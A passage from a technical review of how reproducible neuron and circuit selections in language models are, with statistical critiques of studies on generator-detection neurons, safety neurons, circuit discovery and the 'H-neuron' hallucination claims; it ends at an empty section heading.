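Suppose each neuron's score is an average over n examples, as in ranking by mean difference, and two runs share a fraction f of their examples. The shared examples contribute the same error to both scores, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If σ² is the variance that one example contributes, the difference between the two scores has variance

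2σ²(1 − f)/n

With fresh samples, f is 0 and the variance is 2σ²/n. Sharing data multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − f). At f = 0.75 this factor is one half, so two runs that share three quarters of their data agree as closely as two fresh samples four times the size. The number of neurons that cross a fixed cut-off is roughly proportional to the standard deviation, so it roughly halves too.

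Two training sets from the same five-fold split share exactly 75% of their texts. Two training sets from different shuffles of the same 7,500 texts share 80% on average. Each Jaccard value in the results by Blicharz and Grunwald is based on 105 pairs of training sets, and 75 of those pairs come from different shuffles.

The grid has the same problem, and it gets worse as the sample grows. The researchers had 9,996 texts per generator to draw from. Two random draws of 1,000 share about 10% of their texts, but two draws of 7,500 share about 75%. The table covers GPT-4 text in the cells where the average list has roughly 80 neurons.

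| Texts per draw | C | List length | Jaccard | Share of one list missing from the other | Texts two draws share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 88 | 0.282 | 56% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 82 | 0.425 | 40% | 20% |
| 3,500 | 0.01 | 78 | 0.553 | 29% | 35% |
| 7,500 | 0.005 | 80 | 0.751 | 14% | 75% |

If only the sample size mattered, going from 3,500 to 7,500 texts would multiply the missing share by √(3,500/7,500), or 0.68, lowering it from 29% to about 20%. With the overlap included, the expected factor is 0.42 and the missing share should be about 12%, which is much closer to the actual 14%. The same comparison for the other five generators gives factors between 0.40 and 0.50, so the overlap very likely accounts for much of the improvement at the largest sample size.

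Correcting for the effect gives a rough estimate of the similarity on fresh data. For GPT-4 text, two independent samples of 7,500 would probably have a similarity of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 in the grid. The same correction lowers the range for the 15 cross-validation runs from 0.67–0.76 to roughly 0.40–0.55. These are only estimates, because the rule is exact only for scores that are simple averages, and an L1 probe chooses its neurons jointly. Similarities around 0.5 would still be far above chance, but a second team using its own texts should then expect about a third of the list to change.

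The overlap also weakens the requirement that a neuron appear in 12 of the 15 lists. Each text is in four of the five training sets in every shuffle, so it is in 12 of the 15 overall. A neuron that the probe selects only when one unusual text is in the training data would therefore appear in 12 lists and pass. Few neurons will depend on one text, but the example shows how weak the threshold is. Because of the overlap, these frequencies also differ from those that stability selection uses for its error bound, which assumes half-size subsamples.

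The choice of settings also biases the results upward. Blicharz and Grunwald chose C = 0.005 and 7,500 texts because, among settings with at least 50 neurons per draw, this one had the highest similarity for its least stable generator. Luck probably explains only a small part of the bias, since the lowest similarity was 0.676 at the chosen setting and about 0.58 at the next-best settings. The larger issue is that the headline numbers describe the best case. A researcher who tunes C for accuracy, or who has 2,000 texts, would usually get a lower score.

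There is also a bias in the other direction, because Jaccard similarity counts swaps between near-duplicate neurons in BERT's layers as changes. Some of the turnover may therefore be harmless for a reader who only wants to know what kind of signal the probe uses, though it still matters for choosing which neurons to study.

### Changing the selector or the generator

Changing the selection rule alters the list of neurons more than resampling does. Blicharz and Grunwald applied a second rule to the same training data, keeping each neuron that had an individual AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 and passed a strict significance test. The overlap between these lists and the L1 lists ranged from 0.05 for MPT to 0.19 for Cohere.

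Much of this gap is due to the difference in list length. For GPT-4, the AUROC list probably contains most of the L1 list. For MPT, the AUROC rule kept 784 neurons and the L1 probe 61, so their Jaccard similarity of 0.054 corresponds to about 43 shared neurons, or 71% of the L1 list. The two rules disagree most clearly on GPT-2, where they select 86 and 85 neurons but share only about 15. Two L1 runs on GPT-2 text share about 68. Most of the neurons that the L1 probe uses for GPT-2 are weak predictors alone and are selected because they improve the prediction when combined with the others.

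Changing the generator has an equally large effect. Blicharz and Grunwald compared generators using only the neurons that appeared in at least 12 of 15 lists. The resulting sets had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.073 across pairs of generators, with a maximum of 0.244 for Cohere and Mistral. The maximum is well below 0.4, the low end of the corrected range for two samples of the same generator's text, so sampling noise alone cannot explain the difference.

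The pattern of overlaps supports the same conclusion. Four of the generators (GPT-4, Mistral, LLaMA and Cohere) were instruction-tuned, while GPT-2 and MPT are base models. The neuron lists for any two instruction-tuned generators overlap at 0.08 to 0.24, and those for the two base models at 0.12. Overlap between an instruction-tuned generator and a base model is at most 0.05, and three of these pairs share no neurons. BERT's last layer also holds 30% to 36% of the selected neurons for each instruction-tuned generator, but 13% for GPT-2 and 4% for MPT. With only two base models, these differences could be peculiar to GPT-2 and MPT.

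Across all six generators, 17 neurons belong to at least three of the sets, and ten of them are in the last layer. Blicharz and Grunwald also patched and ablated the selected neurons and tested them on unseen generators, but those experiments examine what the neurons do, not whether the selection is repeatable.

### Safety neurons and the seed of a probe

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, looked for neurons that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so that they could make a model harder to misuse by retraining only those neurons. They counted each output coordinate of two projections inside each feed-forward layer as a neuron, and took its highest value over the words of a prompt. For each layer they trained a linear probe, standardized its weights, and kept the neurons whose weights were positive and more than about three standard deviations above the layer's average.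 Their selector is therefore a dense probe with a cut-off, not an L1 probe.

They ran two stability tests on ten models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they changed only the probe's random seed, the Jaccard similarity averaged 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. When they replaced one set of harmful prompts with another, it averaged 90.2%, and no model fell below 83.9%.

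The seed result is surprising because the data did not change, and a converged probe with a squared penalty should be the same whatever the seed. The runs probably did not converge to a unique solution. Behrouzi and colleagues describe the training loss but mention no penalty on the weights. If a probe uses thousands of neurons and can separate the two classes perfectly, training can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger. The loss then has no minimum, and the weights depend on where training starts and when it stops.

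Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to neurons near the threshold and to redundant neurons. This is plausible because a probe can move weight between correlated neurons with almost no increase in loss. They do not report how far below the threshold the missing neurons fell, which would show whether the explanation is correct. Whatever the mechanism, the variation comes from the training procedure, and adding a penalty and training longer would probably remove most of it.

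In nine of the ten models, changing the harmful prompts altered the lists less than changing the seed did, which is also odd. If the two runs in the dataset test had used different seeds, their lists would have varied with the seed as well as with any effect of the data. The test therefore probably used the same seed for both runs, so both probes started from the same weights. In that case, the 90.2% includes agreement due to the shared starting weights.

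Reusing the same benign prompts, from a collection of reasoning questions, also inflates the figure. The average activation on these prompts, and any error in it, was the same in both runs. For a selector based on mean differences, with classes of equal size, this alone would reduce the noise between runs by about 30%, as much as sharing half the data would.

A more serious problem is that harmful requests differ from reasoning questions in topic, style and length, as well as in harmfulness. A neuron that responds to the style of reasoning questions would separate them from either set of harmful prompts, and so would appear on both lists. The high overlap is good evidence that the lists do not depend on one collection of harmful prompts, but testing whether the neurons respond to harm would require changing the benign prompts as well.

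Neither test measures ordinary sampling noise. Measuring it would require fresh prompts from the same sources and a probe that gives the same result every time on the same data.

### Importance scores and the cut-off

Some resampling studies select neurons by their estimated effect on the model's output, without a probe. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which fill in missing amino acids in a protein sequence. The task was to restore a missing amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in the protein. They scored each neuron by estimating how much the model's prediction would change if the neuron's activation came from a version of the sequence with the other copy of the segment altered. They kept only as many top-scoring neurons in each layer as they needed to preserve about 80% of the performance.

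They did this for five seeds, each with newly sampled sequences, 500 of them used for the selection itself. The results therefore reflect sampling noise, with much less data shared between runs than in the BERT experiment. In ESM-3, 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in at least one list (36%) appeared in at least four of the five. In ESM-C, 3,510 of 19,233 did (18%). The BERT lists were more stable, with 41% to 57% of neurons appearing in at least 80% of the lists, even though stray neurons had more chances to appear in 15 runs than in five. The greater overlap between the BERT samples may be one reason for the gap, but the selectors also differ.

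Attention heads were selected much more consistently than neurons. The same threshold kept 149 of 180 heads in ESM-3 and 102 of 124 in ESM-C, more than 80% in both. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that neuron selection was noisier because the method kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer and because some neurons matter only for particular examples. The neurons that passed the threshold were mostly those with the highest importance scores. An equally long list ranked on importance alone would overlap with the consistent set by 84% in ESM-3 and 80% in ESM-C, so much of the turnover is among lower-ranked neurons.

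Heads are sometimes less stable than other units. *MechSparse* (2026), a paper on choosing which parts of a model to fine-tune, repeated its scoring with a different seed. The selected feed-forward blocks had a Jaccard similarity of 0.967, and the selected heads only 0.560, although the scores had a correlation of 0.999 across the two seeds. *MechSparse* attributes this to many heads having similar scores near the cut-off, so that tiny changes decided which of them were selected. A list can therefore lose more than a quarter of its members even when the scores agree almost perfectly. Its stability depends on how many candidates score close to the cut-off, and a large language model usually has far more neurons than heads that could do so.

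### Resampling circuits

The most systematic work on resampling comes from circuit discovery, which looks for the connections (edges) between a model's components that produce a certain behaviour. The procedure is similar to selecting neurons. It scores every edge on a sample of prompts, averages the scores, and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the whole circuit discovery procedure on 100 bootstrap samples. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561 across three small language models and three tasks. The circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the older and smaller GPT-2 small.

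The bootstrap avoids the main weakness of cross-validation, at least for averaged scores, which is that overlapping folds understate sampling noise. Given the original data, the averages from two bootstrap samples of size n are independent, and each has a variance of about σ²/n. Their difference is therefore about as noisy as the difference between two fresh samples of size n, even though the bootstrap samples share many prompts. The shared prompts appear in different proportions, which is enough to restore the missing noise. By this reasoning, 0.561 reflects sampling noise better than the 0.67 to 0.76 for BERT.

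Méloux and colleagues also replaced the prompts with new ones from a similar distribution, which gave 0.790, and with paraphrases, which gave 0.799. They conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. This is hard to accept as it stands, because new prompts bring their own sampling noise and, with equally large datasets, should not agree better than bootstrap samples do. The three conditions may not be comparable. For instance, the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks, so their average is over a different mix of tasks, which could be easier or harder.

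Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose reporting a circuit as stable if its mean Jaccard similarity is at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap samples. None of the six BERT lists reaches 0.8, even with overlapping training sets. However, the threshold should depend on list length, and nobody has established one for neuron lists.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) kept the overlap between subsamples low. They drew four subsamples of 1,000 from about 10,000 examples per task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. If the draws are independent, two subsamples share about a tenth of their examples.

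One study compared two ways of scoring an edge, both of which add up gradients along a path from an altered input to the original one. The usual method weights every step equally, while the alternative weights each step by how much the activation changes there. Circuits found with the alternative overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a better rule can reduce it without more data.

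"Seed" can mean different things in this literature too. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varies the analytic choices behind circuit discovery, the seed determines which prompts are sampled. Its instability score (lower is more stable) was 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits are more stable than chance, but by a much smaller margin than the factors of 150 or more for neuron lists would suggest. Large sets overlap considerably by chance, so ratios to chance are of little use for comparison unless the sets are similar in size.

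### Steady lists of the wrong neurons

A high overlap between repeats can also come from a selector that hardly responds to the data. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, using several rules for ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row produces one output coordinate of a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared rankings from eight text samples with rankings from 128 samples that included those eight. Including the smaller sample in the larger one can make the rankings look more stable. In *RACE*, where the smaller sample is 100 of the 378 coding problems, it makes the difference between averaged scores about a quarter less noisy than separate samples would. With eight out of 128, the noise falls by only about 6%.

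For each rule, Eswar and colleagues took the 30% of rows it ranked least important. Two random lists of that size would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.18. Ranking by average activation gave 0.934, and Wanda, which multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs, gave 0.981. Two methods that trace the model's output back to its components, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, gave 0.756 and 0.635.

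Then they set the supposedly unimportant rows to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was about 98 for the rows chosen by integrated gradients, 830 for relevance propagation, 140,000 for average activation, and 360,000 for Wanda. The last two rules were the steadiest, but they had picked rows that the model needed. A ranking by weight size alone uses no text, so it would return the same list every time.

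## A published list examined again: hallucination neurons

In December 2025, a research team reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict when the model will hallucinate, or confidently give a false answer. They called these H-neurons, for hallucination-associated neurons. By September 2026, other researchers had repeated or adapted the selection at least five times with different models, datasets and penalties, which makes it possible to check how much of the claim depends on one particular list.

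### The original selection

The team asked each model trivia questions from the public TriviaQA dataset, ten times each, with settings that let the answers vary. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and left out questions where it admitted not knowing. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

Next they scored how much each neuron contributed to its layer. A feed-forward layer multiplies its neurons' activations by a weight matrix and adds up the results, so one can calculate the vector hⱼ that neuron j would produce alone. The score, called CETT, is

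CETTⱼ = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the layer's whole output and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The team averaged the scores over the answer words and, separately, over the remaining words, which gave two sets of scores per response. Only the answer-word scores from wrong responses counted as positive examples. The answer words of correct responses and the remaining words of all responses were negative examples. This discourages the probe from selecting neurons that respond to any factual claim.

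The H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights in an L1 probe trained on these examples. The team chose the regularization setting C to maximize the sum of the probe's held-out accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons switched off. This rule favors neurons that the model can perform well without, so later evidence that a model still answers well without its H-neurons is not independent of how the team selected them.

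The same probe detected wrong answers on biomedical and web questions, and also in the base versions of the instruction-tuned models. Multiplying the H-neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3 changed how readily the models went along with false premises, misleading context, a user's doubts or harmful requests. The team concluded that H-neurons drive a general tendency towards "over-compliance".

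None of these tests repeats the selection. Each model's list comes from one fit at one value of C. Cavus and colleagues point out that the original report tests whether the probe transfers between datasets but does not measure whether the neurons overlap. The evidence therefore supports the detection claim much better than the localization claim.

One of the original conclusions depends on which neurons are on the list. The team ranked all neurons by how little their weights changed during instruction tuning and found that H-neurons tended to rank high. They took this as a sign that hallucination originates in pre-training. The tendency was clear in Mistral-Small, where the average rank was about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Gemma and Llama models they report only that the average was above 0.58, where 0.5 would be typical. A tendency that small could disappear if an equally accurate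 probe selected other neurons.

### The list at other penalties

Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B. At C = 1.0, the probe gave 38 neurons positive weights. According to the replication's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, the probe was 76.5% accurate on 780 questions that were not in the training data. Its accuracy was 77.7% on a second test set that overlapped with the training data, so leakage explains very little of the result.

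The number and identity of the selected neurons changed a great deal with C. *Week 2*, a progress report on the same replication, gives 219 positive neurons at C = 3.0, with accuracy about four points higher. Both lists are well below 0.1% of the model's 348,160 neurons, so the original headline claim holds at either setting.

The neuron with the largest weight at C = 1.0 was number 4288 in layer 20, whose weight was 1.65 times that of the runner-up. *Neuron 4288* examines it in six ways and finds no support for treating it as a hub:

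- It is absent from the list at C = 0.3 and below, first by weight at C = 1.0, fifth at C = 3.0 and eleventh at C = 10.
- Used alone, it predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.590. Another neuron on its own reaches 0.703.
- Removing it from the probe costs about one percentage point of accuracy.

Nguyen calls the neuron an artifact of L1 regularization. That fairly describes its rank, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A neuron that is useful only in combination with others will normally enter an L1 list late and have a low AUROC alone, even if it isn't an artifact. The replication also cites a correlation of 0.492 with an unselected neuron as a sign that the probe picked one member of a correlated group. At that correlation, the two neurons share only about a quarter of their variance, so neither could easily replace the other. The most relevant result is the drop in accuracy,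 which shows directly that the probe hardly depends on neuron 4288.

Cavus and colleagues also used Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA and C = 1.0, but their probe selected nine neurons. Their penalty was relatively stronger at the same C because their way of labelling responses left fewer training examples. The scale of the activations matters too. With standardized scores and hundreds of examples, C = 1.0 is a very weak penalty and should let in far more than nine neurons. They describe no standardization step, so they probably fitted the probe to raw CETT scores. On raw scores, a neuron that varies half as much needs twice the weight to have the same effect, which doubles its penalty. The probe would then favor neurons whose scores vary more, which can make the list more repeatable without making it better at identifying which neurons carry the signal.

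### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour sits in a few neurons, and apply them to H-neurons. They change the original selection method in two ways that affect how to read the results. They keep every neuron with a non-zero weight, including those with negative weights, which signal correct answers. They also count explicit refusals as incorrect, so a question the model declined all ten times goes into the hallucinated group, whereas the original study excluded such questions. Some of the selected neurons may therefore respond to refusals, which are almost the opposite of hallucinations.

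Three of the checks use one dataset at a time. The correlation check finds the unselected neuron most correlated with each selected one, and raises a warning if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner with an absolute correlation above 0.7. The bootstrap check refits the probe on at least five resampled training sets and raises a warning if the mean Jaccard similarity is below 0.7. The ranking check refits the probe with a penalty on squared weights (L2), which spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of choosing among them. It then ranks all neurons by the size of their L2 weight, takes as many from the top as the L1 probe selected, and raises a warning if fewer than half of the L1 neurons are among them.

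Gemma 3 4B fails all three checks on all three datasets, which are TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine).

| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a partner above 0.7 | Mean bootstrap Jaccard | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

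In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons have a partner with which they correlate above 0.7. Their shared response to the label can't explain this on its own, so the neurons must also vary together among responses with the same label. If two neurons shared nothing but the label, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with it. To reach 0.7, at least one of them would need a correlation of about 0.84 with the label, which for normally distributed scores means an AUROC of about 0.985 from that neuron alone. The entire eight-neuron probe reached only 0.974 on BioASQ, the easiest of the three datasets.

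Part of this shared variation may come from how CETT is calculated. All neurons in a layer have the same denominator, so their scores rise together when the norm of the layer's output shrinks and fall together when it grows. Response length may also contribute. *Week 2* reports that 36 of the replication's 38 neurons tracked response length more strongly than truthfulness when Nguyen averaged their scores over the whole response, although the original method averages over the answer words only.

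Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so they are not interchangeable. The highest correlation was 0.973, which does indicate a near-copy, but Cavus and colleagues do not say how many of the 19 neurons have correlations close to that. They also do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner above 0.7. If most neurons in Gemma do, the check would raise a warning for nearly any list. The warning would still be justified, but it would reflect the model's activations in general, and we would learn little about H-neurons from it.

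### How much five resamples can show

If the lists are of equal length, the bootstrap scores mean that two refits share about 6.5 of 8 neurons on BioASQ and 2.5 of 4 on NQ-Open. Five refits give ten pairs, which are not independent because each refit appears in four of them. Without a measure of spread, we can't distinguish BioASQ's 0.69 from the 0.7 needed to pass. The other two scores are far enough below 0.7 that they would probably still fail with more resamples. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are empirical guidelines, not principled bounds.

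The bootstrap probably understates how much the neuron list would change in a full repeat. Each refit reuses the same generated responses, whereas a new run would generate new ones, and the model would no longer be always right or always wrong on some questions. The team did an independent repeat on TriviaQA but does not report how many neurons its list of ten shares with the first list of nine. The reported overlaps between datasets are consistent with the list of ten, and the overlap between models is consistent with the list of nine, so at least two neurons seem to have been on both lists, because they appear in both comparisons.

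The NQ-Open probe's AUROC also varied between runs, from 0.628 in the table of detection results to 0.702 in the table of transfer results. Cavus and colleagues attribute the difference to run-to-run variation in L1 selection. An L1 fit to the same data should give the same answer each time, so the data probably changed, through new responses, a new split into training and test questions, or both. The difference of 0.074 is more than half of the 0.128 by which the lower AUROC exceeds chance. The NQ-Open list is the least reliable of the three, and its four neurons should count for little in any comparison.

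The ranking check is very strict for lists this short. On TriviaQA, an L1 neuron counts as a miss whether it ranks eleventh or last of 348,160 by L2 weight. The scores of 0 to 25% show that the two probes emphasize different neurons, which correlated activations should cause. Reporting the L2 rank of every L1 neuron would show whether the misses fell just outside the top ten or far below it.

### Overlap between datasets

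The fifth diagnostic runs the selection separately on each dataset and counts the neurons that each pair of lists shares. TriviaQA and BioASQ share four (a Jaccard similarity of 0.286), TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. Gemma's TriviaQA list shares three neurons with the BioASQ list of MedGemma 4B, a version of the model fine-tuned for medicine.

Cavus and colleagues compare these counts with random draws from all 348,160 neurons, and get a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the four neurons shared by TriviaQA and BioASQ and 10⁻⁴ for the one shared by TriviaQA and NQ-Open. A fairer null limits the draws to neurons related to the label. If only 100 neurons were realistic candidates and both probes picked among them at random, they would share four or more in about 0.3% of cases, so the overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ is probably real. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open probes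 would share at least one in about 35% of cases, so that overlap is unremarkable.

The bootstrap scores are a better baseline. Two refits on the same dataset have a similarity of 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.69 for BioASQ, compared with 0.286 between the two datasets. The lower similarity between datasets suggests that the probes pick up different things, beyond sampling noise. But two TriviaQA lists already disagree so much that the disagreement between datasets can't be attributed entirely to such a difference.

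Neuron 4146 in layer 16 recurs most, appearing on the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists for Gemma and on the BioASQ list for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further experiments and do not claim that it encodes hallucination, because it may only represent a larger correlated group. They did not switch it off on its own.

### The suppression test

For the remaining diagnostic, the team multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 2 while the model answered 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds. They also intervened on equally many randomly chosen neurons from the same layers as a comparison. The table shows the share of correct answers.

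| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons × 0 | Selected neurons × 2 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing H-neurons has a causal effect that suppressing random neurons does not reproduce. On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but suppressing random neurons also lowered it by 1.4 points, more than half as much. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

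The reported p-values, below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ, do not support the localization claim, because they come from a test that compares suppression with the unchanged model. Almost any intervention on a network will differ significantly from no intervention if the sample is large enough. The claim needs a comparison between suppressing the selected neurons and suppressing the random ones. That would require many random sets, to show how much their effects vary, but the table has a single figure for them with no spread. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* for neurons linked to errors in generated references, and got p = 0.062.

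The p-values are probably also too small. On 500 questions, a fall of 0.9 points amounts to four or five answers. Even if five answers had changed, all for the worse, an exact version of the test would give p = 0.06. To get 0.026, the team almost certainly pooled all 2,500 answers from the five seeds. But the seeds must have reused the same questions, because accuracy varied by less than a point between them, while five different samples of 500 questions would typically vary by about two points. The pooled test therefore treats five answers to the same question as independent evidence.

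A further problem for the interpretation is that switching these neurons off lowered accuracy, when it should have raised it if they promote hallucination. Cavus and colleagues' lists may mix neurons that signal wrong answers with neurons that signal correct ones, so their experiment is not a clean test of the original claim. They also did not check whether the intervention damages the model's general abilities, which they name as the most important follow-up.

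### Transfer to other kinds of questions

Cavus and colleagues also trained a probe on each dataset and applied it unchanged to the other two. All six transfers did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868 and an average of 0.73, compared with 0.83 when a probe was tested on its own dataset. The NQ-Open probe reached 0.809 on BioASQ, although the lists selected on those datasets share no neurons.

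AUROC slightly overstates how well this would work in practice, because it measures only whether wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. With the cut-off it had learned on BioASQ, the BioASQ probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, which is about chance. A user would have to set a new cut-off for each kind of question.

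In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained L1 probes on CETT-style scores in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, across six domains: trivia, legal holdings, financial news sentiment, school science, moral judgements and code vulnerabilities. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when they applied a probe to another domain. The gap ranged from 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini.

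The evaluation sets have only 26 to 264 examples, and individual results are unreliable. For Llama on financial sentiment, the AUROC is 0.890 in the main table and 0.662 in the robustness analysis. The average over 30 model-domain combinations is much steadier, and the overall gap is too large to be noise.

The two studies are easier to reconcile because they used different tasks. Cavus and colleagues used three sets of factual questions with free-form answers. Only one of Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains is like this, and the other five ask the model to choose from fixed options. Few people would call a wrong sentiment label or a missed code vulnerability a hallucination. A failure to transfer between trivia and code vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence against a shared signal for made-up facts.

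Answer format may explain much of the pattern in their results. The best transfers between domains were from science to law (0.722) and from law to science (0.698). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields involve structured logical reasoning, but these are also the only two domains with four or five answer options per question. Some other transfers were far below chance, such as 0.210 from code to moral judgement in Nemotron-Mini-4B, where both tasks have two possible answers. If the model tends to say "yes" wrongly in one task and "no" wrongly in the other, a probe that has learned to recognize the answer itself would get the second task backwards. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the result as evidence of anti-correlated hallucination mechanisms. The answer-format explanation does not require such mechanisms, though they did not test it.

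Chen and colleagues found a similar failure when the task stayed the same. They trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in one field of a generated reference, such as the title or the year. The probes scored between 0.46 and 0.59 when applied to a different field. Changing the type of fact may therefore be enough to make a probe fail, even when the format hardly changes.

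Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of neurons. Their main experiment does not test this directly, because a probe can also fail to transfer if the same neurons matter in both domains but with different weights. They also retrained each probe with five seeds and compared the selected neurons, finding a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.467 (range 0.351 to 0.640). They take this moderate agreement as confirmation that the neurons reflect real signal rather than one random initialization. But the seeds more likely changed the data split or the value of C that cross-validation chose from a grid with tenfold steps. Either way, on average about a third of the neurons selected in one run are missing from another run in the same domain.

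### The case for the original claim

The original team could reasonably answer that none of this refutes their main results. They claimed that a small set of neurons predicts hallucination, not that the set is unique, and every group that repeated the selection found a probe that beats chance on its own kind of data. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the original team as careful because it tested generalization only to new questions in related domains.

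Their strongest evidence is causal, but Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) point out in *Readable but Not Controllable* that it concerns over-compliance, not factual errors. This distinction helps to explain why the replications seem to disagree. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Nguyen instead measured how often Gemma followed a false context against its own knowledge. That share rose from 64.2% with the 38 neurons switched off to 70.5% with their activations tripled, while eight random sets of the same size changed it very little. The H-neurons seem to have some effect, but only 138 of the 1,000 test questions ever changed outcome.

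The original evidence on harmful requests is less secure. The team cut off each response after 256 tokens, and *Week 2* reports that Gemma often opened with a long disclaimer, so the harmful part came after the cut. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase in compliance shrank from 6.2 points to 3.0 and was no longer significant. Later re-scoring in the *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* found an effect under one grading scheme but not another.

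The original team also acknowledges that simply suppressing or amplifying neurons is not enough to control hallucination effectively. But they go beyond their evidence when they treat H-neurons as the underlying computational mechanism. Nguyen's comparison with random sets rules out the possibility that any 38 neurons would have the same effect, but it does not show that these 38 are special among neurons that carry the same signal. Cavus and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a stronger control that draws the comparison neurons from those highly correlated with the selected ones.

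## Lists compared across datasets, selection methods and retrained models

Two runs on different datasets can return different neurons because of sampling noise or because the datasets engage different parts of the network. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) partly separates these causes in an experiment on safety. Several research teams have reported small sets of parameters that make a language model refuse harmful requests. Developers would like to freeze such a set so that later fine-tuning cannot weaken the refusals. Freezing the set makes sense only if it does not depend much on which harmful requests a team used to find it.

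### Safety neurons on ten datasets

Li and colleagues repeated four published methods, which look for individual weights, neurons, whole layers, or parts of the low-rank weight updates that LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, adds to a model. The neuron-level method, SafeNeuron, counts each row or column of five weight matrices per layer as a neuron. For each harmful query, it scores every neuron by how much the model's internal representation changes when the neuron is removed, and keeps the 1,000 or 2,000 highest-scoring neurons in each matrix. The final list contains only the neurons kept for all 200 harmful queries.

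None of the four methods trains a classifier on activations, so they are not probes. SafeNeuron has no penalty that makes it choose between neurons with nearly identical activations, but neurons near its cut-off can still enter or leave the selected set.

Li and colleagues ran SafeNeuron on ten datasets of 200 queries each, which gave ten lists of neurons. Nine datasets were samples from one public collection, and the tenth was the one SafeNeuron's developers had used. The overlap in the table is the number of neurons on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one. For the middle column, Li and colleagues also ran SafeNeuron on harmless queries and took the neurons selected in that run off all ten lists. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

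| Model | Overlap of ten lists | Overlap after the removal | Share of common neurons also selected on harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 | at least 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 | at least 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.17 | at least 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 | at least 82% |

Li and colleagues call the overlaps low to moderate because an ideal method would score 1. No selector working from 200 queries could be expected to reach that, and overlap across ten lists is a stricter measure than pairwise Jaccard similarity. Even in the least favorable case, where each neuron outside the common core appears on four or five of the lists, overlaps of 0.62 and 0.48 correspond to pairwise similarities of about 0.77 and 0.66. SafeNeuron's lists are therefore fairly stable before the removal.

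Most of the agreement between the ten Llama 2 lists comes from neurons that rank highly on almost any text. Of every 100 neurons on at least one list, 62 were on all ten. After these high-ranking neurons were removed, only 16% of those left were on all ten lists, so at most about 7 of the 62 shared neurons can have remained, even if all the other 38 did. The two-dataset test in *NeST* reused its benign prompts, and its high overlap also partly reflected something other than harm.

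The neurons that remain after the removal are probably fragile. They pass the cut-off on all 200 harmful queries but miss it on at least one harmless query, which suggests that many of them are close to it.

### Sampling noise and the source of the data

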